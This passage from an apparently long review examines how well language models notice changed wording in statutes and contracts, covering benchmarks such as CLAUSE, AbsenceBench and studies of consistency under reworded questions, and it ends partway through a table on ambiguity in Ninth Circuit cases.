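*NitiBench+* tested its best models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1, only in a separate ranking that always used the law in force at the time of the decision. With the court's sections in the prompt, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. These results don't show how the models would answer if a section were edited.

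They had also learned much of the law in training. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 without any statute in the prompt, higher than any open-weight model scored when allowed to search the law. If such a model answers correctly with the statute in the prompt, the answer may come from that text or from training. Editing the statute would help to show which.

Some studies suggest that models fall back on old law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes an earlier test called LawShift, in which leading models kept applying outdated legal concepts after amendments to Chinese statutes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on 60 Indian contract-law cases. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, correctly answered all 20 cases on contract formation, but only 7 of the 10 that involved a 2018 amendment and the case law around it. Meta AI got 5 of those 10 right, and Perplexity got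 6. Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they may also have been harder than the formation cases.

A model can't answer questions about an invented statute from memory. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) used short statutes full of made-up words, with provisions that amounted to "every parkinse is a rolang", and asked GPT-3 whether a given subsection applied to a stated fact. GPT-3 struggled even with these. GPT-3 is now several generations out of date, but the method still works for any model.

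In disputes over modifiers, made-up words rule out arguments that depend on what the words mean. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, part of the argument was that nobody stores telephone numbers with a number generator. If the statute had used made-up nouns, neither a judge nor a model could have made that argument, and both would have had to rely on grammar alone. An invented statute in ordinary English avoids this problem, though a model may then recognise the real statute it is based on.

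Models can also make mistakes before they start interpreting a law. An amending act often contains only instructions, such as "in section 5, replace 'and' with 'or'", which someone has to apply to get the new text. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Prior and colleagues had models apply such instructions and compared the results with the official texts. The results matched exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, but an exact match is a sensible standard because a court may later give weight to a comma.

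### Changing the facts

A model should also change its verdict when the rule stays the same and an important fact changes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Changes Matter?* with 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases. The model had to name every article of the criminal code that applied. In one pair, the edited version of a bribery case added a go-between and had a suspect turn himself in. Article 67, which allows a lighter sentence, applies when a suspect surrenders, so the list of articles should change.

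Chen and colleagues describe edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, but every edit of the first kind alters the facts and leaves the wording of the criminal code unchanged. The results therefore show whether models notice material facts, but they don't test whether models notice a changed word or comma in the law, since a model that had memorized the code could pass without reading any statute.

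After edits that should change the answer, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right articles 69% of the time. A prompt that led it through the legal reasoning raised this to 71%, and worked examples raised it to 74%. Exact matching is strict, because a list with one extra article counts as wrong.

Chen and colleagues also report a score for "change alignment", which their main text defines as

Align(f) = E[ 1{ f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x) } ]

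Here x is the original case, τ(x) is the edited case and f gives the model's answer. The term in braces is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same, and E takes the average. As printed, the formula gives credit for any change in the answer. If an edit turned a theft into a robbery, a model that changed its answer from theft to arson would still score 1. An appendix instead describes the measure as an average score on the edited cases, so it is unclear what GPT-5.2's 74% means. The share of exact matches is safer to rely on.

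The paper's list of edits that should not change the verdict includes rewording the facts and changing the defendant's gender or wealth. But the reported results for GPT-5.2 come from cases with deliberately misleading text added. In these cases, the model usually changed its answer when it should have kept it. That is a weakness, but resisting attempts to mislead is a different skill from ignoring an innocent change of wording.

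Training a model on pairs of situations that differ in exactly one condition, such as whether an exception applies, can make it much better at spotting a material fact. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) reports that a small decision model trained this way got both answers right on 98.7% of pairs involving new rules, compared with 30% without this training. The paper does not claim that the model follows rules, because the model may have learned a pattern of decisions that doesn't depend on the rule it is given. A test that keeps the facts fixed and changes only the rule would settle this, but it had not yet been run.

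### Can a logic program check the model's reading?

Chen and colleagues also built LexGuard, a system in which a solver rather than a language model makes the final decision. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. A model first translates the criminal code into such conditions. Two copies of GPT-5.2, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, then pick out the facts and suggest articles that might apply. The solver rejects any article whose conditions the facts don't meet.

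In one example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver starts with the most serious provision and works down. Two grams is too little for the provisions on large and medium quantities, and there are no aggravating circumstances, so the solver stops at the provision with a maximum of three years in prison. If the amount were 12 grams, it would stop at the provision with a minimum of seven years, even if the two stories sounded similar.

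LexGuard named exactly the right articles in 77% of the cases where the answer should change, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2 alone. When at least one article in a group of similar offences applied, LexGuard picked out exactly the right ones 89% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. Each case took about ten calls to the model and cost eight cents.

The solver seems to be essential. Chen and colleagues tested the systems on a separate collection of real cases and scored them by F1 on the articles that define particular crimes. LexGuard scored 79, GPT-5.2 alone scored 70, and LexGuard without the solver scored 61. The two opposing copies apparently lowered the score when the solver didn't check their suggestions.

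LexGuard still has trouble with some kinds of fact. In a breakdown of about 300 of the edited cases, it scored 81 out of 100 on those same articles when the edit concerned what the defendant did, and 51 when it concerned the defendant's state of mind or role in the crime. Only 24 cases were of the second kind, but intent is plausibly harder to turn into a yes-or-no condition than a weight in grams.

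A solver can only be as good as the translation it works from, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions. Accidental ambiguity causes the same problem. To translate the law in *Lockhart*, the model has to make "involving a minor or ward" a condition of one offence or of all three. The solver will then apply that reading to every defendant, and its output won't show that the justices split six to two over how to read the list.

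## Do models catch altered wording in contracts?

A judge usually applies a text that the parties or the legislature have already settled, but a lawyer reviewing a draft contract has to check whether the text itself is right. The other side may have changed a word since the last draft, or a template may lack a clause that the client needs. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the construction firm Perini, whose contract with a casino did not rule out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission cost Perini $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

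Their benchmark, CLAUSE, tests whether models notice flaws that the researchers planted in contracts.

### How the researchers altered the contracts

Roy Choudhury and colleagues took about 1,100 real contracts from two public collections, CUAD (commercial contracts of many kinds) and ContractNLI (mostly confidentiality agreements). They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to introduce flaws by rewriting passages, which produced 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 edits in total.

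The edits create five kinds of flaw:

- Ambiguity: the wording becomes vague, or a term gets two conflicting definitions.
- Omission: a necessary term or clause disappears.
- Misaligned terminology: the contract uses a term inconsistently, or in a way that departs from its legal definition.
- Structural flaw: a clause ends up in a misleading place, or a cross-reference breaks.
- Inconsistency: deadlines, duties or penalties conflict.

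Each kind of alteration comes in two forms, which makes ten in all. In one form the altered passage conflicts with the law, and in the other it conflicts with another part of the same contract.

The instructions for the human checkers include an example of an edit that conflicts with the law. It changes a clause under which employees "shall receive overtime pay" at one and a half times the normal rate, so that they "may receive overtime compensation as determined by management". Some edits are smaller, such as an example in one of the prompts that changes an agreement "to act in good faith" to an agreement "to attempt to act in good faith". Many are much larger. One rewrote most of a paragraph in a celebrity's endorsement contract. The company had needed written approval to use the celebrity's name and image, but after the edit it only "should aim to obtain" approval.

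Gemini 2.5 Flash screened the edits by comparing each one with the passage it was supposed to contradict, or with legal text from official websites, and deciding whether the contradiction was strong. Three researchers in language processing then reviewed 13,275 edits and accepted 98.6% of them. The paper describes this as a quarter of the dataset, but it is more than half of the final 23,955. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the paper doesn't mention any lawyer checking the individual edits.

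Gemini screened the contradictions within each contract, with instructions to reject any that were subtle, open to interpretation or recognisable only with legal expertise. The missing comma in Maine's overtime law would have met all three grounds for rejection. CLAUSE therefore tests for fairly obvious flaws, and a model that did well on it could still overlook a missing comma.

### Could models tell altered contracts from originals?

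In the first task, a model read a contract and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the contract contained any discrepancy. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now well behind the best models.

On CUAD contracts with an ambiguity that conflicted with the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 91.8%, so it caught nearly all the altered contracts. But its precision was 48.7%, which means that more than half of its "Yes" answers were about originals. For every 100 altered contracts, the number of false alarms was

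91.8 × (1 − 0.487) / 0.487 ≈ 97

Its overall accuracy of 48.1% then implies that the test had about 102 originals for every 100 altered contracts, and that the model correctly cleared only about five of those originals. It said "Yes" to 92% of the altered contracts and 95% of the originals, so its answers barely distinguished the two. Its F1 was 63.7, whereas answering "Yes" every time would have scored about 66.

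The same calculation for the other models gives these approximate percentages.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 82 |

A model that noticed none of the edits should flag the original and edited contracts at about the same rate, as the two Gemini models did. Llama and GPT-4o-mini flagged the originals far more often. Planting a flaw probably wouldn't make a contract look better, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as length or format.

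The original contracts may also contain mistakes. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a real contract that gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach. If an original contained a mistake like that, "Yes" was the correct answer, but the test counted it as wrong.

It is also unclear whether the models were given both versions of each contract. The researchers write that they supplied the original and the altered document for this task, but the prompt they print has room for only one, and the scores are consistent with the models judging each document separately. If so, the models had nothing to compare, and their poor results are weak evidence of how well they would spot a change when given both versions.

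The tendency to say "Yes" also depended on the type of contract. Llama flagged about 70% of the altered CUAD contracts for most kinds of edit, but only about 15% to 26% of the altered ContractNLI ones.

### Could models find and explain the flaw?

In the second task, models received only altered contracts and had to say whether the flaw conflicted with the law or with another part of the document. With two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time. The models scored between 47% and 64% on CUAD contracts. On ContractNLI, the best result was 73%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash on inconsistencies.

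In the third task, the models had to quote every flawed passage and explain what was wrong with it. A quotation counted as a match if it shared at least one sentence with an altered passage. On the CUAD contracts with legal ambiguities, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half of the edits, and 83% of the passages it quoted matched no edit. GPT-4o-mini missed 90% of the edits. Across all kinds of edit, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed between 27% and 69%. Some of the unmatched passages may have contained genuine flaws in the originals.

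Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that adding a worked example to the prompt made models miss fewer flaws and raise more false alarms. But in their detailed figures, GPT-4o-mini missed more flaws in every category with the example.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores were 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity but 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A hurried reader could easily mistake a clear but incomplete explanation for a thorough one. When the flaw conflicted with a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

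Gemini models wrote the edits, screened them, took the test and graded some of the answers. If these models share a blind spot, the benchmark probably has it too.

### Would the edits change who wins?

A flaw in a contract does not always change how a court would rule. Federal law requires overtime pay for the employees it covers, regardless of their contracts, so an employee who sued for it would probably win under either version of the overtime clause. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, so adding "attempt to" may change nothing. A model could therefore be right to give the same verdict before and after these edits.

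Other edits change the parties' rights without creating a visible flaw. In a contract to promote a medicine, a "Detail" is a sales presentation to a health professional. The original excluded online presentations ("e-details") and presentations at conventions. The edit cut the words "Neither e-details, nor" from the start of the sentence that excluded them, so convention presentations now count. It also made a few smaller cuts, such as the requirement that a presentation be face-to-face.

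This edit could easily decide a dispute, because the number of Details affects what the promoter, Valeant, is paid and whether it has done the minimum work required. The edit is supposed to contradict a clause that requires Valeant to keep records of every Detail, but Valeant can keep those records under either definition. A careful lawyer who saw only the altered contract would have no reason to object to it.

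A tester could check whether a model noticed such an edit by giving it the original for comparison, or by asking a question that depends on the definition, such as whether a talk at a conference counts towards Valeant's minimum. The model should answer "no" under the original contract and "yes" under the altered one. CLAUSE asked no questions like this, and it is unclear whether the models had the original. Its results show that these four models were poor at auditing contracts, but not whether the edits would have changed their verdicts.

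### Do models follow the contract or the usual terms?

Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) came closer to testing verdicts. They took three real contracts, hid one clause in each, and asked how a dispute governed by that clause should come out. In one contract, a booking agency had arranged a concert for the rapper Polo G. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the concert never took place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the reason. In the invented dispute, the artist slipped, got hurt and cancelled. Readers had to choose from four answers, and the correct one was that the agency should receive its full commission.

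Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the 465 lay readers and 59% for the 48 lawyers and judges.

A model might reach 88% by relying on what such contracts usually provide, without using much of the contract in the prompt. To check this, Arbel and Hoffman redrafted each contract, with a model's help, to reverse its commercial direction, so that a contract that had favoured the buyer now favoured the seller. They kept the questions and possible answers the same. They also ran the test with only the contract's title. Accuracy fell to 60% with the reversed contracts and 68% with the title alone.

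The 60% could be either the share of answers that still matched the original contract or the share that matched what the reversed contract implied. Arbel and Hoffman seem to mean the second, since they use 60% as their estimate of accuracy for unusual deals and compare it favourably with the human scores. Either way, a large share of the answers didn't follow the text, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate".

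Removing the text and leaving only the title did not lower the models' accuracy on two of the contracts, a fee agreement with a law firm and a supply contract for bottles. On the concert contract, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The models needed the text of that contract because its terms were unusual.

The same pattern appeared in a larger set of 119 recent commercial contracts, where the six models averaged 87% accuracy. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that rule. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each with a clause that reversed a convention. One such clause let a company with a licence transfer its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. Arbel and Hoffman treat this comparison as suggestive because a model had sorted the clauses into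 usual and unusual.

They also took yes-or-no disputes from 145 other contracts and kept those that models tended to get wrong without the text. Adding the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

Unlike in an ordinary contract review, the decisive clause was hidden in these experiments, so a model that guessed the usual term did not misread anything. The experiments measure how strongly models expect contracts to contain the usual terms. That expectation could mislead a model when the clause is visible and one word makes it unusual. Similarly, when Yoon and colleagues added "not" to a question, models that were confident of their original answer tended to repeat it. A stronger test would leave the commission clause in the contract, change "unless" to "even if", and ask again who gets the money after the agency's own gross negligence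 has stopped the show.

The reversals were also much larger than any decisive difference in a court case. They changed the balance of a whole contract and gave the models many clues at once. If the models still didn't adjust their answers, they might be even less likely to do so after a change of one word. But a single clear word in the clause at issue could also be easier to follow than a general shift in tone.

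### Can a steady score hide changed answers?

A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, using 30 contracts from ContractNLI and one statement about each. They asked nine language models and Jev, a system built to choose between fixed answers, to decide whether each contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it.

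The contract and the statement never changed. The researchers varied only what surrounded the statement and which answers they asked for:

- the statement appeared alone;
- it appeared in a list of 17 statements, but the model judged only that one;
- the model judged all 17, with this one first;
- the model judged all 17, with this one last.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version three times, which gave 90 pairs of answers for any two versions. Qwen-3.5-4B got 68 of 90 right both when the statement appeared alone and when it appeared in the list, but nine of its answers changed. Four went from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another. In 22 of the 30 comparisons, the model gained some correct answers and lost others.

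Consistency was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. GPT-6-Astra gave the same answer all twelve times for 28 of the 30 statements, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on 25 statements and wrong on one of them. Some of these repeated errors may come from debatable gold labels, since the researchers reused the existing labels without rechecking them.

They also repeated one version of the request twelve times to see how much the answers varied when the request stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time for 29 of the 30 statements, compared with 23 when the request varied, so most of its instability came from the wording and layout of the request. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer every time for only 24 statements, even with identical requests.

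If a tester deletes a comma from a contract and GPT-5.6 Terra changes its verdict, the deletion may not be the cause, because the model might also have changed its verdict if it had been given the original again. The tester has to run the original several times to find out. The study did not alter the wording of any contract, so it can't show how the models would respond to an edit.

### Comparing two versions

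Ordinary file-comparison software is much better than any model at finding changes. It lines up two texts, finds the text they share, and marks everything else as inserted or deleted. Lawyers call the result a redline. If both files contain clean text, the software will find every moved comma.

Redlining software can't identify which changes matter. Suppose a new draft of an insurance policy replaces "the insurer" with "the company" in forty places and deletes one comma before "which is part of the policy". The deleted comma is the smallest of the forty-one changes in the redline, so a reader who skims will probably miss it, even though it is the only change that could affect a claim.

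It would make sense for the software to find the changes and a model to judge them. Asking a model to do both jobs is riskier, especially if something has been removed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. The texts were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, at 71.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6. On the code changes, no model scored above 40.

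Models found additions far more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability to find additions, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out. A "not" inserted into an indemnity clause would be much harder to notice.

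The researchers suspect that the attention step is responsible, because a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. They found support for this when they put a marker wherever a line was missing, which raised scores by 36% on average. A redline also marks deletions, so a model may do better with one than with two clean copies of a contract.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This suggests they could struggle with contracts, where the change may be a single word, but the test removed whole lines and used models from 2025 or earlier.

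A model can also work from the wrong version of a text. Many legal tools search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a model. *VersionRAG* (2025) notes that successive versions of a statute repeat almost identical wording, which makes them harder for a search to tell apart than versions of a software manual. If the search returns last year's text, the model can read it correctly and still give an outdated answer.

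Summaries carry a similar risk, since their purpose is to leave things out. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) includes summaries of court decisions among the legal uses of models. When a model summarizes a contract, it may leave out a qualification. A summary of the Polo G contract, for example, might state that the agency keeps its commission if the show is cancelled. That is true of nearly every cancellation, but wrong in the one case the parties excluded, gross negligence. File-comparison software would not help a reader find the omission, because almost every word of a summary differs from the original.

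### Unrequested changes when a model edits

A model can also introduce the altered wording itself. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents they edit. They used tasks that can be undone. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each expense category and then, in a fresh session, merged the files back together by date. If both steps are done correctly, the final document matches the original, so any difference is an error.

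They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, with ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits in total. The table shows how closely the three best models' documents still matched the originals, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

The average score fell by about 25 points after 20 edits. The score gives more weight to errors that matter, so this doesn't mean a quarter of the words had changed. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field because general measures of similarity missed such differences. Asking GPT-5.4 to judge the similarity did not solve the problem either.

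The errors were typically severe but few, which makes them hard to catch with spot checks. Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code made the results slightly worse.

These tasks were harder than most requests a lawyer would make, because reorganising a whole document gives a model many more chances to make mistakes than correcting the spelling in one clause. Newer models have also come out since. But contracts commonly go through several rounds of editing, and an error introduced in the second round can remain in the signed version.

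In these experiments, any difference from the original was a mistake. In a real negotiation, the new draft is supposed to differ, so an unwanted change from "shall" to "may" will appear in the redline among dozens of requested changes. The lawyer can at least make sure the redline shows it by comparing the new draft with the last version both sides accepted, instead of relying on the model's own list of changes.

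## Do model readings stay the same when only the question changes, and do models admit ambiguity?

Suppose a tester deletes one comma from each of 100 contracts, and a model changes 20 of its verdicts. To judge how much the commas mattered, the tester also needs to know how many verdicts the model changes when the contracts stay the same and only the wording of the question changes. If it changes 18, the commas may explain almost nothing, but if it changes just one, they probably explain most of the 20.

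Zhang and colleagues found some instability of this kind when they moved a statement to different places in a longer request. Other researchers have reworded the question instead, mostly in disputes about what a word means.

### Nine ways to ask whether the insurer pays

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes modelled on real policies. In one, Steve's car insurance covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his GPS system. Whether the policy covers the damage depends on whether a GPS counts as an accessory. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged these disputes for a 2023 study, with about 30 people judging each one.

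The researchers gave each dispute to 15 models nine times and changed only the question:

- whether Steve is covered, "yes or no";
- the same question, ending in "no or yes";
- whether Steve is not covered;
- whether the model agrees that he is covered, and whether it agrees that he is not;
- whether the model disagrees that he is covered, and whether it disagrees that he is not;
- which of two options is right, A (covered) or B (not covered), and the same with the options swapped.

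To get a verdict, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", or to A and B, as the first token of its answer. They used no random sampling, so any change in the verdict had to come from the change in the question.

A consistent model would give the same verdict all nine times. But both verdicts appeared in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. A coin flipped nine times gives the same result every time with a probability of

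2 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/256

so coin flips would have produced about eight unanimous combinations. The models produced nine.

The models' answers weren't random, though, and some hardly depended on the facts. When asked the plain question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 disputes, including three that gave it in all 138. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A will find Steve covered under five of the nine phrasings and not covered under the other four. The version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions split five to four in 129 disputes.

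GPT-4 did much better. Across the 138 disputes, the table shows how many of the nine phrasings gave each model's more common verdict. The last row shows what coin flips would produce on average.

| Model | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 68 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 0.5 |

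Some of the phrasings are unfair. The researchers acknowledge that many people would stumble if asked whether they disagree that John is not covered. They had no human answers to all nine versions for comparison. The plain question produced a model's less common verdict in only 9% of combinations, compared with 61% when the model was asked whether it disagreed that the person was covered. Without the four most troublesome phrasings, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time in two thirds of the disputes (92), which is still poor for a tool that a judge might consult once.

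Consistent answers alone are weak evidence that a model is responding to a policy's wording. The basic version of Llama-3.2-1B gave the same answer to all five phrasings in 109 of the 138 disputes, more than GPT-4 did. But it had answered "covered" to the plain question in all 138, so its answers can hardly have depended on the policies' wording.

Most of the models had little or no training beyond predicting text, and none generated reasoning before answering. The researchers chose such models as a direct test of Judge Newsom's suggestion that models reflect how people ordinarily use words because they are trained on such a wide range of writing. The results are much weaker evidence about the chatbots that judges can use today. GPT-4, the most capable of the 15 models, dates from 2023.

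Taking the first token as the verdict also ignores any change the model makes later in its answer. This seems to have caused few outright errors, since the first token matched the full answer in 1,217 of 1,242 answers checked manually from one large Llama model.

### Did the models agree with people?

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with the people who had judged the same disputes. For each dispute they calculated

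Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

where p is the probability the model gave to each verdict. They then measured how well Δ predicted the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered. They report this as R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the prediction accounts for, from 0 to 1. With the phrasing that suited each model best, R² was 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for Llama-3.3-70B. No other model scored above 0.27.

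GPT-4's Δ matched the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The researchers chose the cut-off using the human answers, which inflates the model's score. They argue that a tool that gets one in six disputes wrong defeats its purpose. This standard seems too strict for a tool that judges would use alongside others. In Martínez's disputes, the courts agreed with the majority of lay readers only 77% of the time.

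One of GPT-4's worst mistakes involved the word "water". Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a "sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, presumably because paint isn't water. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", with a Δ of 0.85.

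But the prompt had asked GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", a description that fits a bathtub, while the people had received no such instruction. GPT-4 may have overlooked "water" because the prompt directed it to a different phrase. A lawyer who asks a model about the wrong words could likewise cause it to miss the ones that matter.

### Are newer models more consistent?

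Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider ran a similar test on GPT-5 in 2026, with new human judgments but fewer phrasings. Purushothama and colleagues report that rewording the question had fairly little effect on GPT-5's answers when the model reasoned before answering, but the answers still did not correlate well with people's.

Models seem even less sensitive to prompt wording when questions have clear answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam with no extra instructions, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a fixed answer format. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Small models showed no clear effect either, but their scores varied too much to rule one out. The exam questions never changed, and each has one agreed answer, so we can infer little from these results about clauses that readers disagree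 on.

Other results are less reassuring. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of court cases and asked which side should win. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the same model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. Molfetta and colleagues found that superficial formatting cues affected answers to legal questions. In the contract test by Zhang and colleagues, even GPT-6-Astra was inconsistent on two of the 30 statements.

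The best models are probably much more consistent than GPT-4 was, but if rephrasing the question still changes a few answers in 30, that could hide the effect of a comma. Repeating the nine-phrasing test on the best models of late 2026 would be cheap and would show how much inconsistency remains.

### The case for asking a model what words mean

Judges who rely on their own sense of a word tend to overestimate how many people share it, which psychologists call false consensus bias. Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2023) cites this bias as a reason to look for outside evidence. In one of its examples, a fertilizer company's burglary policy required visible marks of a break-in. The burglars left tyre marks but no tool marks, and the insurer refused to pay. An ordinary buyer's expectations of that policy are partly a question of fact, and a judge's own expectations may be a poor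 guide to them.

A survey could answer the question, but it would be slow and expensive, while a model answers in seconds. Purushothama and colleagues summarize the argument that models can be useful without being perfectly accurate, as long as they are more resistant to misuse than the alternatives. This comparison is reasonable. Scher (2025) criticizes models in *Beyond Words* but points out that judges already "dictionary shop", choosing the definition that suits the result they prefer.

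Judge Newsom argues that because models learn from everything from novels and dissertations to gossip columns and comment threads, their answers might reflect how people in general use words. Engel and McAdams made a similar proposal for statutes in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), but warned that a model is only as good as its training data, which companies usually keep secret.

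Some experiments support the optimists. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated an experiment about carelessness with models in place of people. The people in the original study judged conduct more by whether others behave the same way than by whether a precaution would have been worth its cost, and the models did the same. A model reciting the economic theory taught in law schools would have given more weight to whether the precaution was worth its cost, so the result suggests that the models had learned how ordinary people judge carelessness.

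*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's on 19 of them, but the gap was extreme on only four. The models' answers also leaned towards governments and companies more than people's did, which would matter in a lawsuit against an insurer.

Neither study tested how models read a text, and a model whose judgments about careless driving match people's can still overlook the comma in an overtime law.

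### The case against

Waldon and colleagues argue that judges should not put "direct queries" to chatbots, such as "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" They dispute Newsom's premise that the training data reflects natural language use, and they doubt that a chatbot can summarize that data accurately. A model asked what a phrase means may well draw on dictionaries and online discussions of the phrase instead of the many sentences in which people use it. If so, the judge gets a paraphrase of the dictionaries he had already found unhelpful.

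They also tried to make chatbots contradict themselves on Newsom's two questions and found that very small changes to the prompt could reverse the answer. A party could exploit this by trying prompts until one gave the desired result, and a judge could do the same without meaning to. The experiment shows that such prompts exist but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for them and used only two questions.

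Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested the effect of phrasing on a larger scale. Choi took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The models rated their confidence from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Scher reports that GPT-4o sometimes expressed complete confidence in one answer and, after slight rewording, in the opposite one. Choi also found almost no agreement between eight models (0.051, compared with 0.285 among 1,007 people who answered the same questions).

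Three points weaken these results somewhat. Purushothama and colleagues, who share Choi's conclusion, note that some of the machine-written paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a different answer may sometimes have been right. Confidence scores can also vary widely without changing the verdict, since 60 and 95 both mean "yes". Martínez, using different questions and a simpler measure, found much more agreement between models.

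Grimmelmann and colleagues distinguish two objections. The first is that models may not give consistent answers. The second is that, even if they do, we have no good reason to think the answers measure what ordinary people understand. Better models can overcome the first objection without affecting the second. The researchers also argue that no experiment could show that a model interprets correctly, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

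Arbel and Hoffman designed *Generative Gap Filling* partly as a reply. They knew what each hidden clause said, so they could mark every prediction right or wrong. They also report that differently trained models kept giving the same answer when the prompts varied.

This is a good answer for missing clauses, but it only partly meets the objection, because a hidden clause shows what the parties wrote, not which of two readings of a disputed sentence is correct. Arbel and Hoffman also estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and only a third from the specific wording, which a model would have to rely on to notice one altered word.

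The objection that models answer inconsistently was strong against the models of 2023 and 2024 and is weaker against those of 2026, but the objection about what their answers measure has not weakened in the same way. A model that always reads "distribution" in Maine's overtime law as a separate activity, however the question is worded, may be consistently ignoring the missing comma.

### When the text has two readings

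In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, a model could have helped a lawyer most by pointing out that the exemption had two plausible readings. That ambiguity allowed the court to apply Maine's rule in favour of workers. In other disputes, ambiguity lets a court read a contract against its drafter or defer to a government agency. A model that picks one reading and presents it as the meaning hides the ambiguity on which the case may depend. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse.

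Scher tested whether GPT-4 Turbo found ambiguity where judges did. He searched decisions issued from January 2023 to January 2025 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and kept eight. In each, the outcome depended on how the court interpreted a text, the court stated whether that text was ambiguous, and the text was short enough to fit in a prompt.

For each case he had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 100 versions of a question, and GPT-4 Turbo answered each with a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). He did not rely on the single number that the model printed. He took the five numbers it was most likely to give, multiplied each by its probability and added the results:

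score = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ + p₅v₅

If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 100 and 0.3 to 0, its score is 70. Scher in effect treated averages near 0 or 100 as a finding that the text was clear, and averages nearer the middle as a finding that it was ambiguous.

| Case | Disputed words | Court | GPT-4 Turbo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
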